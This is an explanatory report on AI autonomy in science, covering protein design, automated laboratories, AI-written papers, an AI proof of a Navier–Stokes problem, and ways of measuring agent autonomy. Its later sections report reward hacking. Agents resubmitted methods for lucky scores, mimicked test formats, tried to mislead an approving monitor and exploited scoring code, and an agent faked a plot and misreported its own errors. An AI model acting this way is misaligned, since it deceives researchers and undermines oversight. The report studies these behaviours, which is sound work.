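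A sensible precaution is to try an AI-written protocol first on a sample with a known outcome. If a plasmid known to work fails, the fault is in the protocol or its execution, and the researcher learns this without wasting the real sample.

### Designing proteins

Protein design suits AI better because the bench work is standard and a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many drugs work by binding. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design binders for 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available design models, improved the results over several rounds and selected which designs to order. People wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), approved access requests and kept the computers running,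 but gave no scientific advice after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15. These are the shares of designs that bound:

| Set-up | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
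| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Typical campaigns, according to Anthropic | 10–15% |

This is strong evidence of useful laboratory work, because a physical measurement decided each result. The comparison with typical campaigns is less exact, because they had different targets and budgets. Most of Anthropic's targets were familiar benchmarks, although it added two from recent competitions and told Claude to make sure its designs were original. For one target, RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to it, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition, and the model's top-ranked design beat the competition winner.

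Working on one target at a time seems to have helped, but those sessions also had more computing time. They could use up to 2,500 hours on a high-end chip per target, while the combined sessions had 12,500 hours for 13 targets, or about 960 each.

Success varied widely by target. None of 90 designs clearly bound to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein for which several expert groups had failed to design them. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A binder is only a starting point for a drug, which must also be safe, reach the right tissue and improve a patient's health.

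### Laboratories that AI directs

Claude designed its proteins in a single round, without seeing any laboratory results. In an automated laboratory, software can use the results of each experiment to choose the next. The search for a dye oxidant nearly worked this way. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in such laboratories, though Google DeepMind says they are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields.

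The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, shows how a closed loop can go wrong. Its robots mixed and heated powders, software read the resulting X-ray patterns, and an algorithm chose the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the software assumed.

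The robots had made real powders, and the main weakness was the automated interpretation of the measurements. A faster laboratory makes such errors worse, because each misread result also influences the choice of the next experiment.

### Learning from slow and noisy results

An AI system can improve by trying many things and keeping what works, provided it can find out quickly and correctly what worked. A program that checks a proof in one second can check about 31 million in a year, but a cell experiment that takes three weeks can be run only 17 times in a row. A laboratory can test hundreds of samples side by side, but this doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and robots can't make cells grow much faster.

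Some of the delay is avoidable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of one compound. After 19 minutes, Claude reported a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The laboratory's report had taken four days, mostly because of waiting between jobs. But faster analysis can't shorten a slow experiment.

Zitnik describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, noisy and delayed. The leukaemia study gives an example of the noise. Two of its three new candidates, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13 cells. The third, KIRA6, was also weakest in those cells but was 175 times as potent in KG-1a cells. If the team had tested KIRA6 only on MOLM-13, it might have dropped its best candidate. A failed experiment can mean that the idea is wrong or that the test used the wrong cells, dose or timing.

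False successes are a problem too. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and a test detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones. It will pass eight true hypotheses and four or five false ones, so about a third of the apparent discoveries will be wrong. Repeating the test on those 12 or 13 would remove most of the errors but take more laboratory time. Generating and testing 1,000 hypotheses of the same quality would increase both true and false discoveries tenfold, and would cost more.

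Cost also makes it hard to tell whether a hypothesis generator is any good. If one generator's ideas work 20% of the time and another's 10%, researchers would need to test about 200 ideas from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The liver study compared three drugs with two. Until someone pays for a much larger comparison, claims that AI proposes better hypotheses than specialists will rest mostly on selected successes and judges' opinions.

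The published record is a poor substitute for new experiments because journals seldom print failures. Gottweis and colleagues list this as a limitation of Co-Scientist, which can't learn from unpublished negative results and may propose an idea that several laboratories have already abandoned. Zitnik suggests that scientists should keep choosing the experiments while AI maintains a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. A laboratory could start such a record now, and its failed experiments would be the most useful part because no outside system has them.

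## Running a whole project without a researcher

Machine-learning experiments often take less than an hour and need no laboratory, so an AI system can run a whole project in that field. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, takes a project from an idea to a finished paper. In mathematics, where a program can check a proof, agents have gone further and solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

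### From an idea to a manuscript

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that only needs the user to name a subfield of machine learning. It then builds up a list of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experiment plan. It searches a database of papers and drops any idea that looks too much like existing work.

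In one project, the system proposed making an image classifier depend less on shortcuts by slowing down learning in certain parts of the network. A shortcut is a misleading cue, such as a colour that happens to go with a label, and a classifier that learns it may fail when the colour changes. The system began by colouring a standard set of handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the digit. It also fixed a crash, balanced the data so that no combination of colour and digit was missing, and added photographs of faces and birds.

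Every project has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and changing one component at a time to see which ones matter. Within a stage, the system tries many versions of the experiment. A model writes the code for each version, and the harness runs it for up to an hour. If the code crashes, or if a second model flags the plots as unclear or misleading, the system marks that version as buggy. It then picks several versions to work on next, including buggy ones to repair and working ones that a model judge rates as promising. At the end of the stage, a model judge picks the version for the next stage to build on, so a mistake that makes the results look good can carry over into all the later stages.

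The system writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and searches the literature for up to 20 rounds to add citations. Finally, an automated reviewer produces five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

### What the reviewers decided

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared its results with those of an experiment at NeurIPS, another conference, in which separate groups of people reviewed the same submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject.

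| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people, and its balanced accuracy is similar to theirs. But it accepts more poor papers, while people reject more good ones, and this difference matters when most of the papers are poor. Suppose 10 of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the automated reviewer would accept eight of those 10 and 47 of the other 90. Human reviewers would accept about five and 15. The finding that newer models write better papers relies on this lenient reviewer, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

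The test with human reviewers took place at an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the organisers' consent. Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers among the 43 under review. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, but the other two did not score high enough. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

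The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had the same chance as an average submission, there was a 97% chance that at least one would be accepted. One acceptance is therefore a low bar, although it was still remarkable for papers whose text and code no person had edited.

People chose which papers to submit, filtering the output at every stage for ideas that suited the workshop, code that did what the idea required and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. A user would still have to find the good ones, though. The one-in-three success rate is for hand-picked papers, and the rate without human selection was probably lower. Common faults included naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea correctly and inaccurate citations.

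### What accepts the result

Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) independently examined the public code for The AI Scientist and similar systems in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*. They found that the first version of The AI Scientist came with 500 conference papers for comparing its judge's scores with human ratings. The successor's code no longer includes this test, so users have no ready way to check whether its judge agrees with people.

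Their survey covers 139 public code repositories as they stood on 10 June 2026, and records what decides whether a result is good enough:

| What accepts a result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| A program | 48 |
| A model judge | 33 |
| A program, with an optional model judge | 19 |
| Nothing | 39 |

The collection includes benchmarks and software libraries as well as working agents. It has no category for human approval, so some of the 39 may leave the decision to a person. A language model wrote the records, but the researchers checked 44 of these classifications against the code and found no errors. About a quarter of the repositories rely on a model judge alone.

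The survey also links fast repetition to narrow outputs that a program can score. Among 25 repositories added in June, the researchers measured no case of an agent producing open-ended work in under ten minutes, though two repositories had settings that would allow it. Later systems still need people to provide a starting point, such as a dataset and an objective for Kosmos or a problem for ScientistTwo.

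### A Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours

The strongest case for autonomy comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid of density 1,

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Proving C or D would show that a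 blowup can happen under a smooth force.

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. One can easily write down a flow that blows up and then solve the equation for the force that would produce it, but that force usually blows up too. The agents had to find a flow for which the enormous terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. They found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its core shrinks and speeds up, and its energy stays finite.

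People chose the problem and steered the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They had separate groups of agents try to prove and disprove smoothness. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, switched to a further-trained model and passed useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

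According to Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same problem, OpenAI at first said that the run had needed very little human input. In its published account, OpenAI describes several interventions that the run needed, none of which was a mathematical idea from a person. The follow-up prompts used the agents' own results. The run therefore fits Level 4 on King's scale, where people set the goal and provide the resources.

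Resources were a large part of it. The software developer Simon Willison estimated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of them, which would cost $6.5 million at the same prices. OpenAI's own estimate is several million dollars.

### What the proof checker settles

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step without human judgement. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or from 10,000 agents. This makes huge, messy searches worthwhile, since nobody has to read the failed attempts.

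Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If the formal statement had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. Reading one statement takes far less time than checking a proof of about 100 pages, but it requires an expert.

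Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves credit. Quanta Magazine traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built blowups by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. The weakness of these blowups was that the combined force was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, collaborating privately, spent most of a year extending the method with help from several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a blowup in the Euler equations under a smooth force. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

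OpenAI acknowledges that the pair reached that result first, but claims the Navier–Stokes result as its own. Buckmaster says the pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and does not know whether OpenAI used the data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. The company says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

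Buckmaster found it suspicious that the agents used a smooth force, because hardly anyone else was taking that route. But OpenAI had assigned agents to versions C and D, which allow a force, and the agents could have found the earlier papers by searching a stored copy of the internet. This innocent explanation is possible but unproven. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) points out that the important question for other scientists is whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

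### Agents that train safer models

Most research has no proof checker, but a program can measure success in some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. The researchers chose the behaviours and the tests, and the agents chose how to retrain the models.

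Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one behaviour in parallel. Each reads a survey of the literature and the results so far, then proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it. The agent can keep trying for up to 48 hours.

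The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests, which penalizes neglecting any of them. Methods are disqualified if separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following show that they make the model less capable.

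The leading methods also improved all ten behaviours on a test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, though partial ones. On sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not see a result and try again, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. If luck alone made the scores of 150 equally good methods vary by two points, the top scorer would look about five points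 better than it was. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without making the model less capable, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine them.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten behaviours that the agent was trying to improve, so the result doesn't show that an agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

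### Correct results that nobody needed

In both cases, people picked the problem and a program could check whether an attempt had worked. Critics argue that this leaves out the hardest part of research. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by one of them, Terence Tao (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they value such problems mainly as landmarks, because solving one used to require new ideas that others could study, simplify and teach. An AI system can produce the solution without the understanding that used to come with it, and rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

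Lean had verified the Euler proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge, so mathematicians could be certain that the theorem was true long before they could learn much from the proof. Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and apologised that the published write-up was still "AI slop".

In *Claude-shaped science*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes giving up on making Claude work like a graduate student and instead letting it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that Schwartz and Claude first built for physics. Similar calculations appear in many fields, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen others. Many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their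 fields.

The best-known example uses an equation that Rampal Etienne wrote in 2005 to test the neutral theory of ecology, which treats births, deaths and migration in a forest as random, with no species favoured. The equation took too much computation to run at scale. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that BootLoops applied it to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows. Ecologists already had other ways to test the theory, so an ecologist has to judge how much this calculation adds.

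A problem chosen for an AI can still be hard. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that experts knew how to do in principle but that seemed too large. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a post on the blog 4gravitons, reports that Claude succeeded about a month later. Von Hippel calls the result a significant next step in an existing research programme, for around $1,000, and says it reveals little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. Many scientists have a next step they lack the time to compute, and few can spend millions on one problem, so the low price may matter more to most of them than the Navier–Stokes result.

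### Are choosing and judging improving too?

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies to the medallists from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich. Nguyen argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that a community can interpret an AI system's proof just as it interprets a person's. Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways.

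There is some evidence for this reply. Claude picked out Etienne's equation itself, after Schwartz asked it to look beyond physics. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. So on a problem with a clear score, the agents no longer seemed to need a person to choose the approach. But they tended to choose the same approach, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Requiring them to submit only ideas that a model judge rated as novel produced more unusual methods. In the simulated conversations, the winning method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

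The evidence is much weaker where no score exists. In *TASTE*, newer models were still near chance at telling which of two research proposals experts preferred. An attempt to check published astrophysics with Claude Opus 5.5 also went badly. Its author claimed to have found 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that these came from detailed checks of only 659 papers, although the project had screened 50,000 for simpler problems such as plagiarism. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first was about a paper that said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this wording was a little generous but supported by the evidence, and he found the AI's "correction" barely readable. A few examples can't show how many of the 872 are wrong, but someone now has to check them all before any can be useful.

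So far, agents have shown that they can choose how to reach a goal, but there is much less evidence that they can pick a worthwhile one. Doğan may well be right about the long run, though.

### Fabricated and selected results

A long run gives an agent many chances to make a result look right, and few people will read the whole log. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes an earlier project with Claude Opus 4.5 that took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. The finished paper was sound, but Schwartz had to catch serious problems. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of finding the underlying errors. It reported no further mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them. It also produced a convincing plot with uncertainty bands that it had essentially faked. Asking the same agent to check itself again is therefore a poor test, though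 a physicist who knew what the plot should look like could see that something was wrong.

Selective reporting is a danger here, as it is in data analysis. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by freezing each method's paper before the agent saw any results, so that it could not invent a new rationale afterwards. A user can similarly save the agent's plan and its criterion for success before the run starts, and then repeat the winning experiment with new random settings, because a gain that disappears was probably luck.

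### Optimising the score

An agent working to raise a score may do so without achieving the goal behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the test's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only the lucky resubmissions worked, and none became a reported result.

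The rate of 2.4% is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The safeguards probably also helped keep the rate low, since the scoring ran in a separate program and the agents could not open the hidden test. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin describe a project without this separation, in which an agent exploited its access to the code that scored it until the developers changed the design. Anyone setting up a long run should keep the scoring code and the final test data where the agent cannot reach them.

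### Errors that spread between agents

Large teams of agents share notes so that they don't repeat one another's work. This seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, though the researchers ran each version only once. But a forum can spread mistakes as well as good ideas. These agents could also extend one another's code, so a flaw in a leading method could pass into later ones.

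Jeff Clune, who helped build The AI Scientist, hopes for communities of AI agents that build on earlier discoveries, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). Such communities would also build on their own errors. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would reject a false theorem before other agents used it. In a field without an automatic verifier, a thousand agents running on the same model might all accept the same flawed argument, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

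*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to AI safety research. Even if no agent sabotages the work, agents could make a convincing case that a new model is safe while missing a systematic error that human reviewers also miss. The developers would then release the model with false confidence. Adding more agents of the same kind would not solve this. A long chain of results is safer to rely on if someone outside the project has first rebuilt an early result from the raw data, without access to the agents' notes.

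## Measuring how much an agent does unaided

People have helped with even the most autonomous projects so far, by choosing the problem, correcting a misread column or moving agents from one task to another. Researchers have four main ways to measure what agents do without such help, and an agent can look nearly autonomous by one measure and heavily dependent on people by another.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
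|---|---|---|
| Scores on closed questions and open tasks | Whether a model can solve a problem that someone else has defined | Choosing the problem, and work that needs experiments |
| Unaided success rate by task length | How often agents finish real work of a given size | Tasks that nobody gave to an agent |
| Frequency of intervention | How often people stepped in | How much each intervention contributed, and errors nobody noticed |
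| Time horizon | The human task length at which an agent succeeds half the time | Work that a program cannot score |

### Closed questions and open tasks

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark of problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Olympiad medallists designed its 100 closed questions, each with one short answer that a program can check. Scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote its 60 open research tasks, which can have many acceptable answers and are each meant to resemble one piece of a real project. One task is to work out how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its electrons, spectra and reactivity.

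GPT-5 grades the research tasks against a ten-point rubric that covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. A response needs at least seven points to count as correct. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad questions. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

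The gap between 77% and 25% is also a poor measure of how much harder open research is, because it depends on the pass mark. A response with six points fails, and a pass mark of five would have raised the score. With only 60 tasks, a score of 25% is consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 37%. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its own models got right, which probably lowers their scores relative to those of other companies' models.

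On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, compared with 70% for experts. A model can beat experts on closed questions and still fail most research tasks. Even those tasks come with a complete problem statement, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't test whether a model can propose a new hypothesis or work with laboratory equipment.

Newer tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, include more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported them on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the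 other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful, so the bar is apparently not very high. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

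### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is best known for the time horizon, a measure that expresses an agent's ability in human terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

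The agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and a program scores them. Software and staff look for runs that earned their score by cheating, and human reviewers decide which results to change. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

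P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
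|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.59. The model's predicted success rate is then 66% on a four-hour task and 90% on a task of about 18 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

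Metavert considers the 80% horizon a better guide than the 50% horizon to how much work an agent can do without review. It is better, but an agent that fails one time in five still needs review.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and in 2025 they estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Estimates for the latest models are uncertain. METR's suite contains few very long tasks, and, as *i underestimated ai capabilities again* points out, the times humans need for those tasks are more often guesses. Small changes to the statistical fit also shift the estimates. According to tdko, a forum commenter, METR's correction of a modelling error cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

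In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, it added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The improvement is therefore clearer than any model's exact time horizon.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a clear test of success, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do half of what a scientist does in 12 hours. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced team member would often be faster. METR also found that agents do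 substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

Real assignments are less tidy, so OpenAI studied the work its own researchers give to coding agents. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

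Gear Live (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system that completes only one three-day task in twenty would meet it, even though nobody would rely on that system. Even a reliable intern of this kind would fall well short of autonomous research, because people would still choose the tasks and direct the work. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

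The study's most quoted figure is that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each in a workday would use 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays. An agent that spends an hour on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in that hour.

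Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" per human workday, which the measurement doesn't support. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly objects that three times the running time doesn't necessarily produce three times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had grown too, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

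### When researchers step in

To measure success, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work. The classifier grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded at each one. Unlike METR, OpenAI didn't time people on the same tasks. A wrong time estimate can put a task in the wrong group, and the classifier can mistake a plausible result for a correct one.

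Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. For example, if 13 of 100 tasks succeed unaided and at least 13 more succeed with help, the success rate is 13% or at least 26%, depending on whether assisted successes count.

Counting interventions doesn't show how much they mattered. Telling an agent to continue and telling it which column it has misread each count as one intervention, though perhaps only the second affects the result. Researchers may also step in to save time when the agent would have recovered by itself. A run without interventions may be one that nobody watched, so a low intervention rate is a good sign only if someone checked the output.

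### The November results

OpenAI repeated the exercise with an updated method in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these unaided success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

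The rates also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring mostly means comparing measurements with what is expected, while code that serves models has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. An average over all tasks would hide this difference, so users need the rate for the kind of work they plan to delegate.

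*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, presented the 25% unaided success rate as a 75% failure rate. That is too pessimistic, because the 75% also includes useful work, such as tasks that the agent finished after one hint.

Some of the improvement could also come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI cautions. For example, agents might succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks rose from 26% to 72% of delegated work, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely. OpenAI's September study found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the change may even hide some of the agents' progress.

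The success rates also exclude tasks that researchers kept for themselves. If researchers delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks overstates how well the agent would do on a random sample of their work.

Missing outcomes also make the results less certain. In the September study, OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and left out points on its chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, the classifier labels 32 as unaided successes, 38 as not, and 30 as uncertain. The reported rate would be 32/70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Excluding the uncertain tasks probably also tilts the result towards work that is easy to check, because it is easier to confirm that code passes its tests than that an idea was worth pursuing.

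### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out eight months earlier, are far longer, at 12 hours and 70 minutes.

Naam (2026) makes a stronger version of this comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks, so the ratios combine a real gap with any error in that method. METR's measured 70 minutes is only about six times OpenAI's 12, although a newer model would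 probably have a longer measured horizon.

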